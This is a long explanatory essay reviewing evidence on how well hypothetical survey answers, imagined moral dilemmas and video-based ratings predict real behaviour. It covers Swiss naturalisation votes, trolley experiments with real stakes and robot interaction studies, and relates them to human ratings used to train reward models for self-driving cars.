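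*Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior* (Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto, 2015) reports a 2014 survey that showed invented applicants to 1,979 citizens of the same municipalities. The main analysis included only people who said they had voted in the real referendums. Each person completed ten screens in one of five formats. The formats gave the same details either in a paragraph (a vignette) or in a table (a conjoint design), and showed either one applicant at a time or two. In four formats people accepted or rejected each applicant, and in the fifth they had to choose between two.

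The researchers also gave the last of these formats to students and staff at a university in Zurich. The table shows how far each survey's estimates were from the real votes for 21 effects, such as the effect of coming from Turkey rather than the Netherlands.

| Format | Average error (percentage points) | Largest error (percentage points) | People who accepted every applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
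| Two applicants in a table | 2 | 9 | 56% |
| Two applicants in paragraphs | 3 | 15 | 63% |
| Two in a table, must choose one | 4 | 21 | not possible |
| One applicant in a table | 5 | 19 | 70% |
| One applicant in a paragraph | 4 | 17 | 72% |
| Two in a table, must choose one (university sample) | 7 | 28 | not possible |

Country of origin affected the real votes far more than anything else. Voters were about 15 to 19 percentage points more likely to reject applicants from Turkey or Yugoslavia than similar applicants from the Netherlands. The best survey format reproduced this penalty almost exactly, even though the topic was sensitive and more than ten years had passed since the votes.

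The average errors make the other formats look better than they were. Most of the 21 real effects were close to zero, so a survey that detected no effects would still be nearly right about most of them. The format most like the real leaflet described one applicant in a paragraph. People who read it showed no reliable penalty for any origin, so this format missed the most important fact about the votes even though its average error was only 4 points.

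Hainmueller and colleagues think people paid more attention when they could compare two applicants. People who compared applicants spent about 60% longer on the task, and fewer of them accepted everyone. Someone who accepts everyone without reading pulls the estimated effect of every detail toward zero. For example, if origin changed attentive people's decisions by 40 percentage points and 44% of people were attentive, the estimated effect would be about 18 points. If only 28% were attentive, it would be about 11.

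Inattention of this kind shrinks every effect by the same factor, so it wouldn't distort trade-offs. But some errors in the surveys were uneven. People who had to choose one of two applicants penalised Turkish and Yugoslavian origin about as much as real voters did, but their choices overstated the advantage of being born in Switzerland by 21 points. In the real votes, length of residence made little difference. A Swiss-born Turkish applicant would therefore have done much worse in those votes than a Dutch applicant who had lived in Switzerland for 14 years, but about as well in the survey.

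The surveys were also poor at predicting how many applicants would be rejected. The best survey format predicted that voters would reject 21% of the real applicants, but they had rejected 37%. This error could be acceptable in a reward model, because it affects the overall rejection rate and not the weight given to each of the applicants' characteristics.

The university sample shows why it matters who takes the survey. Its respondents didn't penalize Turkish or Yugoslavian applicants, but they penalized Germans and Austrians sizeably. They may have answered sincerely, but they weren't the people whose votes the researchers wanted to predict. A developer who hires whoever is available to rate driving clips could also end up asking the wrong people.

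### Employers who decided twice

The sociologists Pager and Quillian published a less encouraging comparison in 2005. According to *Factorial Survey Experiments to Predict Real-World Behavior* (Forster and Neugebauer, 2024), employers who said on the telephone that they were open to hiring ex-offenders did not act that way when someone with a criminal record applied. But the survey asked how likely the employer was to hire the person, while the field test recorded whether the employer called the applicant back for an interview. An employer might be willing to hire an ex-offender but still choose to interview other applicants first.

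Forster and Neugebauer tried to remove differences like this. They sent 3,002 invented applications to German firms that had advertised apprenticeships and recorded who got an invitation. Eight weeks later they asked the same employers to take part in a survey, without mentioning the earlier application. Each of the 480 who completed it saw a short cover letter, a CV and an abbreviated school certificate for each of eight applicants. They rated each applicant, then saw all eight together and chose whom to invite.

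A Turkish name reduced the chance of an invitation by 7 percentage points in the real test but made no difference in the survey. The researchers expected employers to hide discrimination, so they also varied something less embarrassing, whether the applicant had dropped out of university. Having dropped out raised the chance of an invitation by 2.8 points in the real test, which could be random variation, but lowered it by 5 points in the survey.

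Employers invited 54% of applicants in reality and 59% in the survey. The two groups of applicants differed slightly, but the survey's overall rate was about right, while both of its weights were wrong. This pattern is the reverse of the Swiss result and would be much worse for a reward model.

The researchers then looked for a subgroup whose answers did predict real behaviour. They looked separately at employers who were less inclined to give socially acceptable answers, took longer, took surveys more seriously, made hiring decisions alone, or found the applicants realistic. The survey results didn't match the real ones any better in any of these groups. Limiting the real data to firms that had also answered the survey didn't improve the match either.

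The respondents were judging something they do at work, so experience evidently doesn't guarantee an accurate answer. Forster and Neugebauer suggest that surveys may work better for decisions that take little effort or money, such as forwarding an email, than for interviews, which take up a firm's time and money. That fits the Swiss case reasonably well, since voters lose nothing by voting against a stranger. But the two studies differ in too many ways to settle the question.

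### When an answer may count

Some economists think answers shouldn't be divided into real and hypothetical ones. Carson and Groves (2007), in *Incentive and informational properties of preference questions*, start from how a self-interested person would answer a survey. They distinguish questions by whether they are consequential, meaning that the respondent thinks the answer may affect what happens and cares about the result. If a question is inconsequential, every answer leaves the respondent equally well off, so economic theory gives no basis for predicting which one they will give.

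A consequential question can still give people a reason to lie, such as promising to buy a new product so that the company will make it. Vossler and Watson (2013), in *Understanding the consequences of consequentiality*, tested these ideas in a real town. They had presented the study earlier in a talk, *The role of consequentiality in the external validation of stated preference methods*, which lists four conditions that together make honesty the best policy:

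1. The respondent cares about the outcome.
2. The authority can make people pay.
3. The question is a yes/no vote on a single project.
4. The more people say yes, the more likely the project is to go ahead.

Suppose a park is worth $30 a year to someone and would cost them $20 in tax. If a yes from them raises the chance of getting the park by p, their expected gain from saying yes is

p × ($30 − $20) = $10 × p

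This gain is positive whether p is one half or one in a million, so they should say yes. If the park were worth only $15 to them, the gain would be −$5 × p, and they should say no. Unless p is zero, its size changes how much they stand to gain or lose, but not which answer is better. The theory therefore predicts that a small chance of influence will work as well as a large one.

However, people may answer honestly without thinking carefully. The theory assumes that they already know what the park is worth to them. When p is one in a million, the person in this example gains only a thousandth of a cent from answering correctly, which is little reason to spend five minutes thinking about the park's value.

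Researchers can remove that uncertainty in a laboratory by setting the values themselves. In one experiment, if a proposal passed, everyone in the room would pay $5 and receive a sum known only to them. Someone due to receive $7 should vote yes, and someone due $3 should vote no. Poe and Vossler combined four studies of this kind and found that 556 of 603 votes (92%) matched the voter's self-interest. Many of the mistakes occurred when the voter stood to gain or lose less than a dollar, but one group of students in Northern Ireland also made mistakes when $2 was at stake, and nobody has explained why.

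### Votes that might take effect

At a sports card show in Tucson, Arizona, researchers tested whether a small chance of influence is enough. They asked groups of visitors to vote on funding "Mr. Twister", a small metal box. If most of the group voted yes, everyone had to pay, and the experimenter turned a handle and gave each of them an old ticket stub from a famous game. In some groups the result was binding. In others, a coin or a die decided whether a winning vote would take effect. The remaining groups knew that no money would change hands. The economists Landry and List ran one of these experiments, and Carson, Groves, List and Machina ran the other. Poe and Vossler report the share of people who voted yes:

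| Experiment and price | Binding | 80% chance | 50% chance | 20% chance | Hypothetical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landry and List, $5 | 33% | – | 32% | – | 84% |
| Landry and List, $10 | 19% | – | 20% | – | 75% |
| Carson, Groves, List and Machina, $10 | 46% | 41% | 48% | 44% | 60% |

Support was similar whenever the vote could take effect, and higher when it couldn't. All but one of these percentages come from fewer than 65 people, so they don't rule out a difference of about ten points between, say, a 20% chance and certainty. But Landry and List's results show a clear gap between votes that could lead to a payment and votes that couldn't.

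Real surveys don't usually state the odds that an answer will affect the outcome. In *Bridging the Gap between the Field and the Lab*, Vossler and Evans had students vote on whether to pay for a classroom recycling container. One group learned only that the experimenters would treat the votes as advice and that more yes votes would make the container more likely. These students were willing to pay about as much as those whose vote was binding. Students who voted hypothetically were willing to pay roughly twice as much.

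Vossler and Watson then studied a referendum in Middleborough, Massachusetts, where the town voted in November 2010 on a small property tax for open space, recreation and protecting the water supply. Supporters had kept the proposal quiet to avoid opposition, so the researchers could survey registered voters who mostly didn't know that a referendum was coming. They also asked how much people thought the survey would influence policy, on a scale from 1 ("not taken into account") to 5 ("definitely taken into account"). About 19% chose 1 and only 8% chose 5.

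In the referendum, 53.5% of people voted yes. In the survey, 50.7% said yes overall, including 57.4% of those who thought the survey might count for something and 25.6% of those who thought it would count for nothing. As the theory predicts, the clear dividing line was between people who thought it would count for nothing and everyone else. However, those people were much less willing to pay than real voters, whereas in most experiments hypothetical answers are too high. The theory makes no prediction about such people, so it is consistent with either result, but a developer couldn't use it to correct their answers.

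Leaving out the people who had chosen 1 didn't improve the overall prediction, which went from 2.8 points too low to 3.9 points too high. It did help in the town's six voting precincts, where the average error fell from about 6 points to 4. The survey was clearly too low in three precincts when everyone was included, but none of the six predictions differed reliably from the real vote once these people were left out.

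This improvement may have a less flattering explanation. In *Land Economics*, Groothuis, Mohr and colleagues studied a North Carolina water conservation survey that randomly assigned the tax proposed to each person. They found that people's belief that a survey matters is related to how they vote in it. Someone who dislikes a tax might vote no and also say that officials will ignore the survey. Removing everyone who thinks their answer won't count could then remove opponents of the tax instead of careless respondents. This problem doesn't affect the ticket stub and recycling experiments, because the researchers decided whose votes would count. Vossler and Watson also list a field experiment by Vossler, Doyon and Rondeau among the studies that typically found no bias when people thought their answers could have consequences.

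### Warnings, confident answers and oaths

Researchers can't always make a question consequential, so they have looked for ways to improve answers to hypothetical ones. One is "cheap talk", a short script before the question that tells people about hypothetical bias and asks them to answer as if the payment were real. Another is certainty correction, in which the researcher asks people who said yes how sure they are and counts the less confident answers as no. Treating the undecided as "no" in Corvallis was a simple version of this.

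*Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias* (Atozou, Tamini and colleagues, 2019) pooled 462 observations from 87 studies. The average ratio of stated to real payments was 1.42 in studies that used such a remedy and 2.52 in those that didn't, and the medians were 1.08 and 1.58. The two groups of studies also differed in other ways, so the researchers used a meta-regression to estimate the effect of each feature while holding the others constant.

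They worked with the logarithm of the ratio. Cheap talk changed it by −0.285 and certainty correction by −0.644. To turn these figures back into ratios, we raise e to each power:

e^(−0.285) ≈ 0.75  and  e^(−0.644) ≈ 0.53

Cheap talk reduced the ratio of stated to actual willingness to pay by about 25%, and certainty correction reduced it by about 47%. If people said they would pay twice what they really would, cheap talk would lower the ratio from 2 to about 1.5, and certainty correction would lower it to about 1.05. But if the ratio began at 1.58, the median without a remedy, certainty correction would lower it to 0.83, and the survey would then understate how much people value the good.

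The effect of a certainty correction depends on how sure respondents must be for the researcher to count their yes. Suppose that 60 people out of 100 say yes, and that 20 of them are very sure, 25 are fairly sure and 15 are unsure. Support is 60% if every yes counts, 45% if the unsure are excluded, and 20% if only the very sure are counted. There is no obvious way to tell which figure is right without a real vote, which would make the survey unnecessary.

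Other reviews also find that these methods help. Little, Broadbent and Berrens, in *Meta-Analysis of the Probability of Disparity between Actual and Hypothetical Valuation Responses*, found that researchers reported a significant difference between real and hypothetical answers in about 60% of 225 comparisons. Cheap talk reduced the chance of such a result by about 44 percentage points and certainty correction by about 68. Yes/no referendums on public goods, which best fit Carson and Groves's conditions, were about 31 points less likely to show a difference than yes/no questions about private goods. Penn and Hu's larger 2018 review of 908 observations, which Atozou and colleagues summarise, found less bias with cheap talk, with certainty questions and when people thought their answers had consequences.

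Some researchers ask people to swear an oath to answer truthfully. The meta-regression doesn't list oaths among its remedies. The closest it includes is "honesty priming", which prompts people to think about honesty before they answer, and it has only four observations of that. An oath could plausibly make people answer more sincerely or carefully, but it can't help someone who is sincerely wrong about what they would do.

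All these figures measure how much people overstate what they would pay, and lowering every answer by the same factor would not improve a reward model. Certainty correction could do harm if people are less sure about safety than about speed, because it would discard more of their judgments about safety.

### Whether a rater's answer counts

When a person's labels train a car that goes on sale, their answers have real consequences, at least from the developer's point of view. But under Carson and Groves's definition, a survey is consequential only if the person believes their answers have consequences and cares about those consequences. A contractor who sketches rewards for blurry clips may not know what the clips are for, or may assume that one label among thousands will make no difference. In Middleborough, nearly a fifth of people thought a survey about their own town would have no influence.

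Telling raters how the developer will use their answers is easy and would probably help. But it wouldn't meet the second condition, because the raters don't bear the consequences of their answers. Someone who marks every fast bend as unsafe makes the car slower for its passengers but loses no time themselves. The voters in Middleborough knew they would have to pay the tax if it passed. Future passengers would be closer to the voters' position than hired contractors are, provided they believed they would ride in the car they were helping to train.

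The form of the answer also affects how easily raters can exaggerate. If a developer averages two people's scores for a clip, and one person gives it 0 while the other thinks it deserves −4, the second person can write −8 to bring the average to −4. A choice between two clips leaves less room for this. But a reward model applies what it learns from one pair to many other situations, so a rater who understood this might give a false answer about one pair to influence the rest. Few raters are likely to be so calculating, and carelessness is probably the bigger risk.

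Developers could also copy the experiments in Tucson and make a random subset of answers binding. For example, a rater could compare two routes on a screen, knowing there was a one in five chance of having to ride the one they chose. This would work for routes, speeds and styles of braking, but not for a clip of a car leaving the road, because the rater would know they would never have to ride in it.

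## Moral dilemmas: imagined and real

When people state a price or vote on a tax, they mostly decide about their own money. An AI system may also have to weigh harm to one person against harm to another. Psychologists usually study such decisions with the trolley problem. In the standard version, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can pull a lever to send it down a side track, where it will kill one. Psychologists call pulling the lever the utilitarian choice because it leads to fewer deaths. Hardly anyone has faced such a decision, so nearly all the research relies on what people say they would do or find acceptable.

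### One mouse or five

Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, staged a dilemma that people could believe was real. One at a time, 192 students entered a laboratory with two cages connected to an electroshock machine. One cage held five mice and the other held one. The experimenter explained that the five mice would get a very painful but non-lethal shock in 20 seconds, unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse instead. No mouse actually received a shock. Another 83 students read about the same situation and said whether they would press the button.

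Of the students who faced the cages, 84% pressed the button. Of those who imagined them, 66% said they would.

All the students had also rated how appropriate the utilitarian choice was in ten trolley-style dilemmas, on a scale from 1 to 5. Each extra point on this scale multiplied the odds of pressing the button by 2.14 among students who imagined the mice. Among those who faced the mice, it multiplied the odds by only 1.35, an effect that could easily be chance (p = 0.41). Starting from the average in each group, one extra point would raise the share who press from 66% to about 81% in the imagined case, but only from 84% to about 88% in the real one. Students who had given more utilitarian answers did, however, have fewer doubts about the real decision and feel less uncomfortable with it.

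This doesn't prove that trolley answers predict imagined choices better than real ones. In *Comparing the Effects of Hypothetical Moral Preferences on Real-Life and Hypothetical Behavior*, Evans and Brandt (2019) tested the difference between the two effects directly and found that it wasn't significant (p = 0.32). They also calculated that the experiment had less than a 50% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference. In their reply, *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, Bostyn and Roets (2019) agreed that the data couldn't settle the question, although they thought the data leaned towards there being a difference. Timing may also have contributed to any difference. The students who imagined the mice did so straight after rating the dilemmas, when they could easily remember their answers and stay consistent with them, while those who faced the real choice came to the laboratory one or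 two weeks later.

It is also unclear how real the choice felt to the students. Afterwards, they said they had been 55% sure, on average, that no shocks would follow. Colman, Gold and Pulford (2019), in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, suspect that many had heard of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, which also used fake shocks. But only 12 students were completely certain, and leaving them out didn't change the results. The votes over ticket stubs in Tucson suggest that people who think a situation has a fair chance of being real may behave much as they would if it were.

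### Money against someone else's pain

The students in the mouse experiment had nothing to gain from either choice. In *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) gave people a financial reason to let someone suffer. Each of 20 participants met a stranger, felt a mild sample shock and received £20. In each of 20 rounds, they could spend up to £1 to weaken or stop a shock to the stranger, and then watched a video of the stranger's hand. They could keep whatever they didn't spend, multiplied by up to ten. The stranger was working for the researchers, and the videos were pre-recorded.

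These people kept £12.52 of the £20 on average. Another 26 people read a short description of the task and said they would keep £1.53 on average. Everyone kept something when the money was real, but only 7% of those who imagined it said they would keep any. The researchers had asked 88 other people to predict the result, and 74% expected real stakes to make people kinder.

People who imagined the task said they would give up £18.47 to spare the stranger, about two and a half times the £7.48 that people gave up when the choice was real. A reward model trained on the imagined answers would therefore give much more weight to the stranger's pain, relative to money, than people's behaviour did.

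However, much of the gap seems to have come from the short description. The researchers tried three more imagined versions, each more detailed than the last, and people said they would keep more money each time. In the most detailed one, 15 people met the stranger, felt the sample shock and worked through all 20 rounds, knowing that the money and the later shocks were imaginary. They kept about as much as people in the real task (p = 0.91). With groups this small, the comparison could have missed a difference of £2 or £3, but the original gap was £11.

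The question also changed from a single decision to 20 separate ones, so the extra detail may not explain the whole result. Still, the result suggests that a vivid imaginary case can produce realistic answers, which is encouraging for anyone who collects ratings from simulations. A generated clip would lack some of what made this case vivid, such as a real person in the next room and a real shock to the wrist.

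### The gap can run either way

Colman and colleagues found the opposite of the mouse result in an earlier experiment about meals for children in a Ugandan orphanage. Participants could click a switch so that one child instead of five would lose a meal. According to *Contextualizing sacrificial dilemmas within Covid-19 for the study of moral judgment* (2022), participants saw photographs and short biographies of some of the children and knew that their decisions would affect the donation.

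| Decision | Imagined | Real |
|---|---|---|
| Shock one mouse to spare five | 66% | 84% |
| Take one child's meal to save five (British participants) | 91% | 80% |
| Take one child's meal to save five (Chinese participants) | 73% | 49% |
| Amount kept out of £20 while a stranger gets shocks | £1.53 | £12.52 |

Real stakes made people more willing to cause harm in the experiments with shocks, but less willing in the experiment with meals. Bostyn and Roets point out that the orphanage would never have received these meals without the experiment, and that the children would lose them weeks later on another continent. Colman and colleagues think it may matter that the victims of the shocks were mice. Nobody has tested which explanation is right, so a developer can't yet tell which way to correct people's answers to imagined dilemmas.

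The size of the gap also varied. Among British participants, and among the students with the mice, the action most people favoured was the same in both settings. Among Chinese participants, a clear majority favoured clicking the switch when the decision was imagined, but the split was almost even when it was real. The imagined answers therefore understated the difference between the two countries, which was 18 percentage points when people imagined the decision and 31 when they made it.

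### Later tests with real stakes

More recent experiments have found some connection between what people say and what they do. In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* (Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues, 2025), 794 participants across two studies chose whether to let two volunteers receive a real, painful shock or redirect it to a third. Their answers to trolley-style dilemmas two weeks earlier "moderately" predicted their choice, according to the paper. In a later essay, *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*, Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest".

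After watching the shocks, the participants faced the same choice again. About a third switched, mostly to share the pain more fairly, and Bostyn found that a participant's first choice did not predict the second, made a few minutes later. A hypothetical answer on a questionnaire is therefore unlikely to predict a real choice any better.

Their reasons also varied. One participant thought the two volunteers sitting together could comfort each other, while another preferred to leave the matter to fate. Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, argue that researchers can't tell from a choice alone how the person reached it, and that an even split could come from people answering at random. The labels used to train a reward model have the same limitation. Someone who redirects the shock to minimise pain and someone who does so because the third volunteer looks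 tougher would give identical labels, but they would disagree about the next case. A two-second clip would also omit who had already suffered, which made so many people change their minds.

In *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, Dickinson (2026) replaced the people on the trolley tracks with bags of money, each representing another participant's $1 bonus. The 301 participants, who had all answered ordinary trolley problems four or five years earlier, decided whether to divert the trolley in 15 situations, one of which would count for real. People whose earlier answers had been consistently utilitarian were about 13 percentage points more likely to be consistently utilitarian with real money (one-sided p = 0.003). But some of the situations were easy because they had bags on only one track. When Dickinson excluded these, the difference fell to 7 points and could more plausibly be due to chance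 (p = 0.058).

Bostyn and others also published a replication of the mouse experiment in 2025. Dickinson describes the results of the work with mice as mixed.

### Judging an act and choosing it

All these experiments compare what people say they would do with what they do. Someone who oversees an AI system instead judges what the system does. Users make this kind of judgment in both ReQueST and DROPJ. Even picking the better of two clips is a judgment, since the rater is comparing two things a car did rather than deciding what to do.

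People answer differently when asked whether an action is acceptable than when asked whether they would do it. In *Discrepancies between judgment and choice of action in moral dilemmas*, Tassy, Oullier and colleagues (2013) gave 240 people written dilemmas, asking some the first question and others the second. A close relationship with the victim affected what people said they would do more than what they found acceptable. In *Being blind (or not) to scenarios used in sacrificial dilemmas* (2024), adding a scenario that explained the situation made people more willing to sacrifice one person to save several, but didn't change how acceptable they found it.

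Virtual reality lets people act out a choice instead of only judging it. Francis, Howard and colleagues (2016), in *Virtual Morality*, used the footbridge dilemma, in which the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man in front of it. People were more likely to push him in virtual reality than to approve of pushing him in a written version. Bostyn and colleagues cite this and a similar study as support for their own result, but the comparison changed both the medium and the question. The study also doesn't show what people would do on a real footbridge, since nobody can die in virtual reality.

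This separation is partly good news for AI oversight. The largest gap in these experiments, over the £20, arose when people could profit from someone else's pain, and a rater who watches clips for a fixed wage has no such temptation. It also isn't obvious that an AI system should copy what people do when tempted. Someone who kept £12.52 might still think it was wrong and want a machine to behave better. In that case, their imagined answer would predict their behaviour poorly but might be a better guide than that behaviour to what they would approve of.

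Michał Białek and two colleagues made a related point in a commentary on the mouse experiment. Few people face a trolley problem, but many judge those who do, and research on imagined dilemmas may help explain these judgments. Bostyn and Roets largely agreed.

But judgments can also change when the case becomes real. In *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real*, Gold, Pulford and Colman (2014) asked people to judge someone else's decision, which makes this experiment the closest to an overseer's task. The possible victims were quiz contestants who could lose their winnings, and the experiment tested whether the verdict depended on the role of the person deciding. In the written version it did, but in the opposite direction from the ordinary trolley problem. When participants judged real decisions being made in the laboratory, the effect returned to its usual direction for what the person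 ought to do and disappeared for whether the act was right. This is more worrying than a change in overall strictness, because it affects which details of a case count in the verdict.

Colman and colleagues describe another experiment with the orphans' meals, in which participants both judged and acted. More people thought it permissible to click a switch than to drag a photograph of the single child into the path of the threat, but the researchers found no significant difference in how many actually did each. People's judgments of what was right were still related to what they did. Developers can therefore probably learn something about behaviour from ratings, but can't treat ratings as a substitute for behaviour.

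### Cars that sacrifice their passengers

People can also approve of a machine that they are reluctant to buy themselves. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, surveyed Americans online about driverless cars that might have to kill their passenger to save pedestrians. In one survey, 76% thought it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. People also liked the idea of others buying cars that would make this sacrifice, but they were more willing to buy a car for themselves if it would protect its passengers at all costs.

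The difference came from the question asked. It wasn't hypothetical bias, because every answer was hypothetical and nobody bought a car or risked a crash. A developer who asks raters which car behaves more morally will train it to sacrifice its passengers, while one who asks which car they would rather ride in will train it to protect its passengers. More realistic clips wouldn't remove this conflict, and might sharpen it if people pictured themselves in the passenger seat. The developer has to decide whose interests the label should represent, since pedestrians are also affected and don't choose which cars drive past them.

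The best-known survey on this subject, *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018), is much larger, with nearly 40 million decisions from website visitors in 233 countries and territories. Each screen showed a driverless car with failed brakes, and the visitor chose which of two outcomes the car should bring about. The researchers varied features such as the victims' age, sex and number, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally, then estimated how much each feature affected the choice. The strongest preferences were for sparing people over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old.

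These are judgments about what a machine should do, so they resemble reward labels more than the mouse experiment does. The enormous sample makes the estimates more precise, but we can't learn from it whether people would judge a real crash the same way. The participants were also website visitors, who are not a random sample of humanity.

Critics also object that the survey forced people to favour one group over the other. When Bigman and Gray (2020) added the option of treating both groups equally, in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, most people preferred the car to ignore features such as age and sex. Forced choices had also distorted some answers in the Swiss citizenship surveys.

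Nyholm and Smids (2016) argued in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars* that trolley problems are a poor model for programming cars, because the outcomes in a trolley problem are certain and a real car has to act on risks. Suppose that staying in its lane carries a 5% chance of killing three people, and swerving carries a 40% chance of killing one. The expected number of deaths is 0.15 for staying and 0.4 for swerving, so the car should stay. A system that had only learned to spare the larger group would swerve. Awad and colleagues offered their results to inform policymakers about public opinion. The objection is weaker against this more modest use than against training a car on the results.

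### What could stand in for a real crash

Nobody has compared these answers with people's judgments of real crashes, and it is hard to see how anyone could. Researchers can't stage a fatal collision, and they couldn't ethically make people believe they were watching one. Waiting for a suitable accident wouldn't help much either, because the car would have to face a choice between two groups with no chance of stopping in time, and investigators would have to establish that its software had both options. A typical crash report describes a car that failed to see someone or braked too late. Even if the right accident happened, the witnesses would be a few shocked people who had never taken the survey.

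*Deontology and Utilitarianism in Real Life* (2022) presents dilemmas based on historical cases, which are one substitute for real ones. Participants found them more realistic, less absurd and easier to take seriously than trolley problems, and spent more time on them. Researchers could do the same with recorded accidents and near misses, asking people to judge a real clip and a generated copy of it. This would show whether people judge the two alike, but participants would still be watching the event on a screen instead of being there.

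A better test would use small harms that really happen, and Dickinson's trolley game could be adapted for this with only a few changes. A program could decide whose dollar to destroy, and each participant could rate matched decisions in random order, some described as imaginary and some that had just cost another participant money. Because the number of bags on each track varies, researchers could check whether people rank the real and imaginary decisions in the same order, and how many dollars on one track they treat as equal to one on the other. Some raters could have their own dollar on the track, so that researchers could compare the judgments of bystanders with those of people the machine had harmed.

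Findings about decisions with a dollar at stake may not apply to decisions about lives. Colman and colleagues warn against generalising even from pain to other kinds of harm, although they note that judgments of imagined economic losses follow much the same pattern as those of imagined deaths. If people rated real and imaginary decisions differently when only a dollar was at stake, there would be little reason to trust survey answers about fatal crashes. Matching ratings would support those answers only on the assumption that the match also holds when lives are at stake, which nobody can test directly.

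## Robots on video and robots in the room

Researchers can't stage a fatal crash to find out how people judge one, but they can easily have a robot bring someone a TV remote control. They can show a person a film of this, have the robot do it again in front of them, and ask the same questions both times. The film shows a real robot, so everything in it is physically possible. If the answers differ by more than people's answers ordinarily vary, either the film left something out or being in the room matters.

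### Fetching a remote control

In *Comparing Human Robot Interaction Scenarios Using Live and Video Based Methods* (2006), Woods, Walters and colleagues divided a conference room in two. On one side, each of 15 people sat in an armchair while a wheeled robot brought them a remote control from the front, the left and the right. On the other side, the same people watched a film of these approaches with an actor in the chair. The film showed the whole room, then switched to the seated person's view as the robot came close. About half saw the film first.

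Most people liked the frontal approach least, both live and on film. The researchers had expected people to like it best, because they could see the robot the whole time.

Fourteen people named a favourite direction in both settings, and the totals were identical: seven chose the right, six the left and one the front. But six of the 14 had changed their answer. Woods and colleagues put most of these changes down to people having no strong preference between left and right. The film therefore reproduced the group's preferences exactly, while it matched the individual's live answer only 57% of the time. Even if each person's two answers had been unrelated, these totals would produce a match about 44% of the time:

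(7/14)² + (6/14)² + (1/14)² ≈ 0.44

The same calculation weakens another result. People named the same least-liked direction live and on film 85% of the time, but chance alone would give about 74% because nearly everyone disliked the front. The answers about speed are better evidence. Thirteen of the 15 people (87%) gave the same verdict on the robot's speed live and on film, against about 47% by chance, although the researchers had worried that speed would be hard to judge on a screen. Agreement about the robot's stopping distance was between 60% and 80%, depending on the direction.

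Matching totals may be enough for a reward model that learns from a large group's ratings, but they are less reassuring when one person supplies nearly all the ratings, as in Kazantzidis and colleagues' main experiment.

*Methodological Issues in HRI* (2006), on human-robot interaction, describes how the same team then repeated the comparison with 42 people in a rented flat. This time people sat or stood in different places while the robot brought them a snack. Both live and on film, they disliked a head-on approach when they were seated or had their back to a wall, and minded it less when they stood in the open. The film had captured how their preference depended on the situation, and a reward model needs to learn this dependence too.

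The film and live ratings differed in one case. People seated at a table rated the robot's approaches from the front as more efficient than those from behind when they watched the film, but their ratings didn't differ reliably when the robot approached them in person. A reward model trained on the film ratings would have learned a preference that people didn't reliably show in the room. This was one of many comparisons, so the difference could be due to chance.

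Comfort ratings hardly differed between film and reality in either study. But in the pilot the robot moved at 0.4 metres per second, less than a third of normal walking pace, and slowed further as it came near. An operator also sat in the room, and people had told the researchers that they found this reassuring. These studies can't show whether a film conveys fear, because people had little reason to be afraid.

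### Opening a door for a robot

*Vid2Real HRI* (Hauser, Chan and colleagues, 2024) used a four-legged robot that needed someone to press a button and open a door. In one film, the robot stopped at the door and waited. In another, it turned its head towards the person, asked them to open the door and looked back at the door. Online, 385 people watched these films and two others, all shot from the point of view of the person meeting the robot. Then 26 other people met the robot in person at the same door, 13 for each of the two behaviours.

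The table compares their ratings of the robot's social intelligence with the comfort ratings Woods and colleagues collected for people standing against a wall. All scores are averages out of 5.

| What people rated | On film | In person |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort, robot comes from straight ahead | 3.62 | 3.33 |
| Comfort, robot comes from the front right | 4.29 | 4.19 |
| Social intelligence, robot waits silently | 3.15 | 3.43 |
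| Social intelligence, robot turns its head and asks | 3.83 | 3.95 |

In both studies the order was the same on film as in person, but the sizes of the differences matched less well. On film, the gap in comfort was about a fifth smaller than in person, and the gap in social intelligence was about 30% larger. Both figures are rough because the groups were small, but they give a developer no reason to think that one correction would work for every kind of rating.

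Online viewers leaned towards saying they would have helped a silent robot that almost nobody helped in person. They rated, from 1 to 5, how closely the response of the person in the film matched what they would have done. The averages were 3.4 for the silent robot and 4.4 for the one that asked for help. In person, one of 13 people opened the door for the silent robot, and 11 of 13 did for the one that asked. The ratings can't be converted into rates of helping, and the groups also differed in age, with an average of 39 online and 21 at the door.

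Attention probably explains part of this. While making the films, Hauser and colleagues noticed that passers-by might not realise the robot needed anything from them. Someone who watches a short film of a robot at a door, and is told to imagine being there, can hardly miss that need. A two-second clip of a car has the same effect, because whoever chose the clip has already decided what the rater should notice.

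### Watching and taking part

People who watch a robot on video also don't interact with it. Tsoi, Sterneck and colleagues (2024), in *Influence of Simulation and Interactivity on Human Perceptions of a Robot*, tried to separate the effect of not interacting from the effect of seeing the robot on a screen. Forty people wore chest cameras while they followed a robot around a laboratory, then let it lead them to pictures in which they had to count objects. Another 40 people each watched a recording of one participant's session online. Two more groups of 40 did the same with a computer model of the laboratory, one group steering a character and the other watching.

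When the task was to follow the robot, people who watched the real recordings rated it more competent than did people who had followed it (5.05 against 4.65 out of 7). In the picture task, people who took part, in the laboratory or the simulation, gave higher ratings than people who watched (an average of 5.56 against 5.20).

People who followed the simulated robot rated its understanding of others higher (2.60 out of 5) than people who followed the real robot did (2.11). Tsoi and colleagues suggest that the simple behaviour of the on-screen characters may have affected the ratings.

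Most of these differences were small. Some could also be due to differences between the people in each group, because Tsoi and colleagues recruited the laboratory group with flyers and by word of mouth, and everyone else through a paid survey website. A better study would bring everyone to the laboratory and randomly assign them to take part or watch.

The evidence on discomfort is thin. In Tsoi and colleagues' picture task, viewers of the real recordings reported slightly less discomfort than people who had been in the room (1.71 against 2.06 out of 7), but this could be chance (p = 0.06). *Comparing the Consistency of User Studies Conducted in Simulations and Laboratory Settings* (2024) compares people who did an assembly job alongside a robot in a laboratory with people who did it in a simulation. The two groups reported similar workloads and similar disruption. Their answers came close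 to showing a difference only when they were asked whether the robot's movements had made them uncomfortable.

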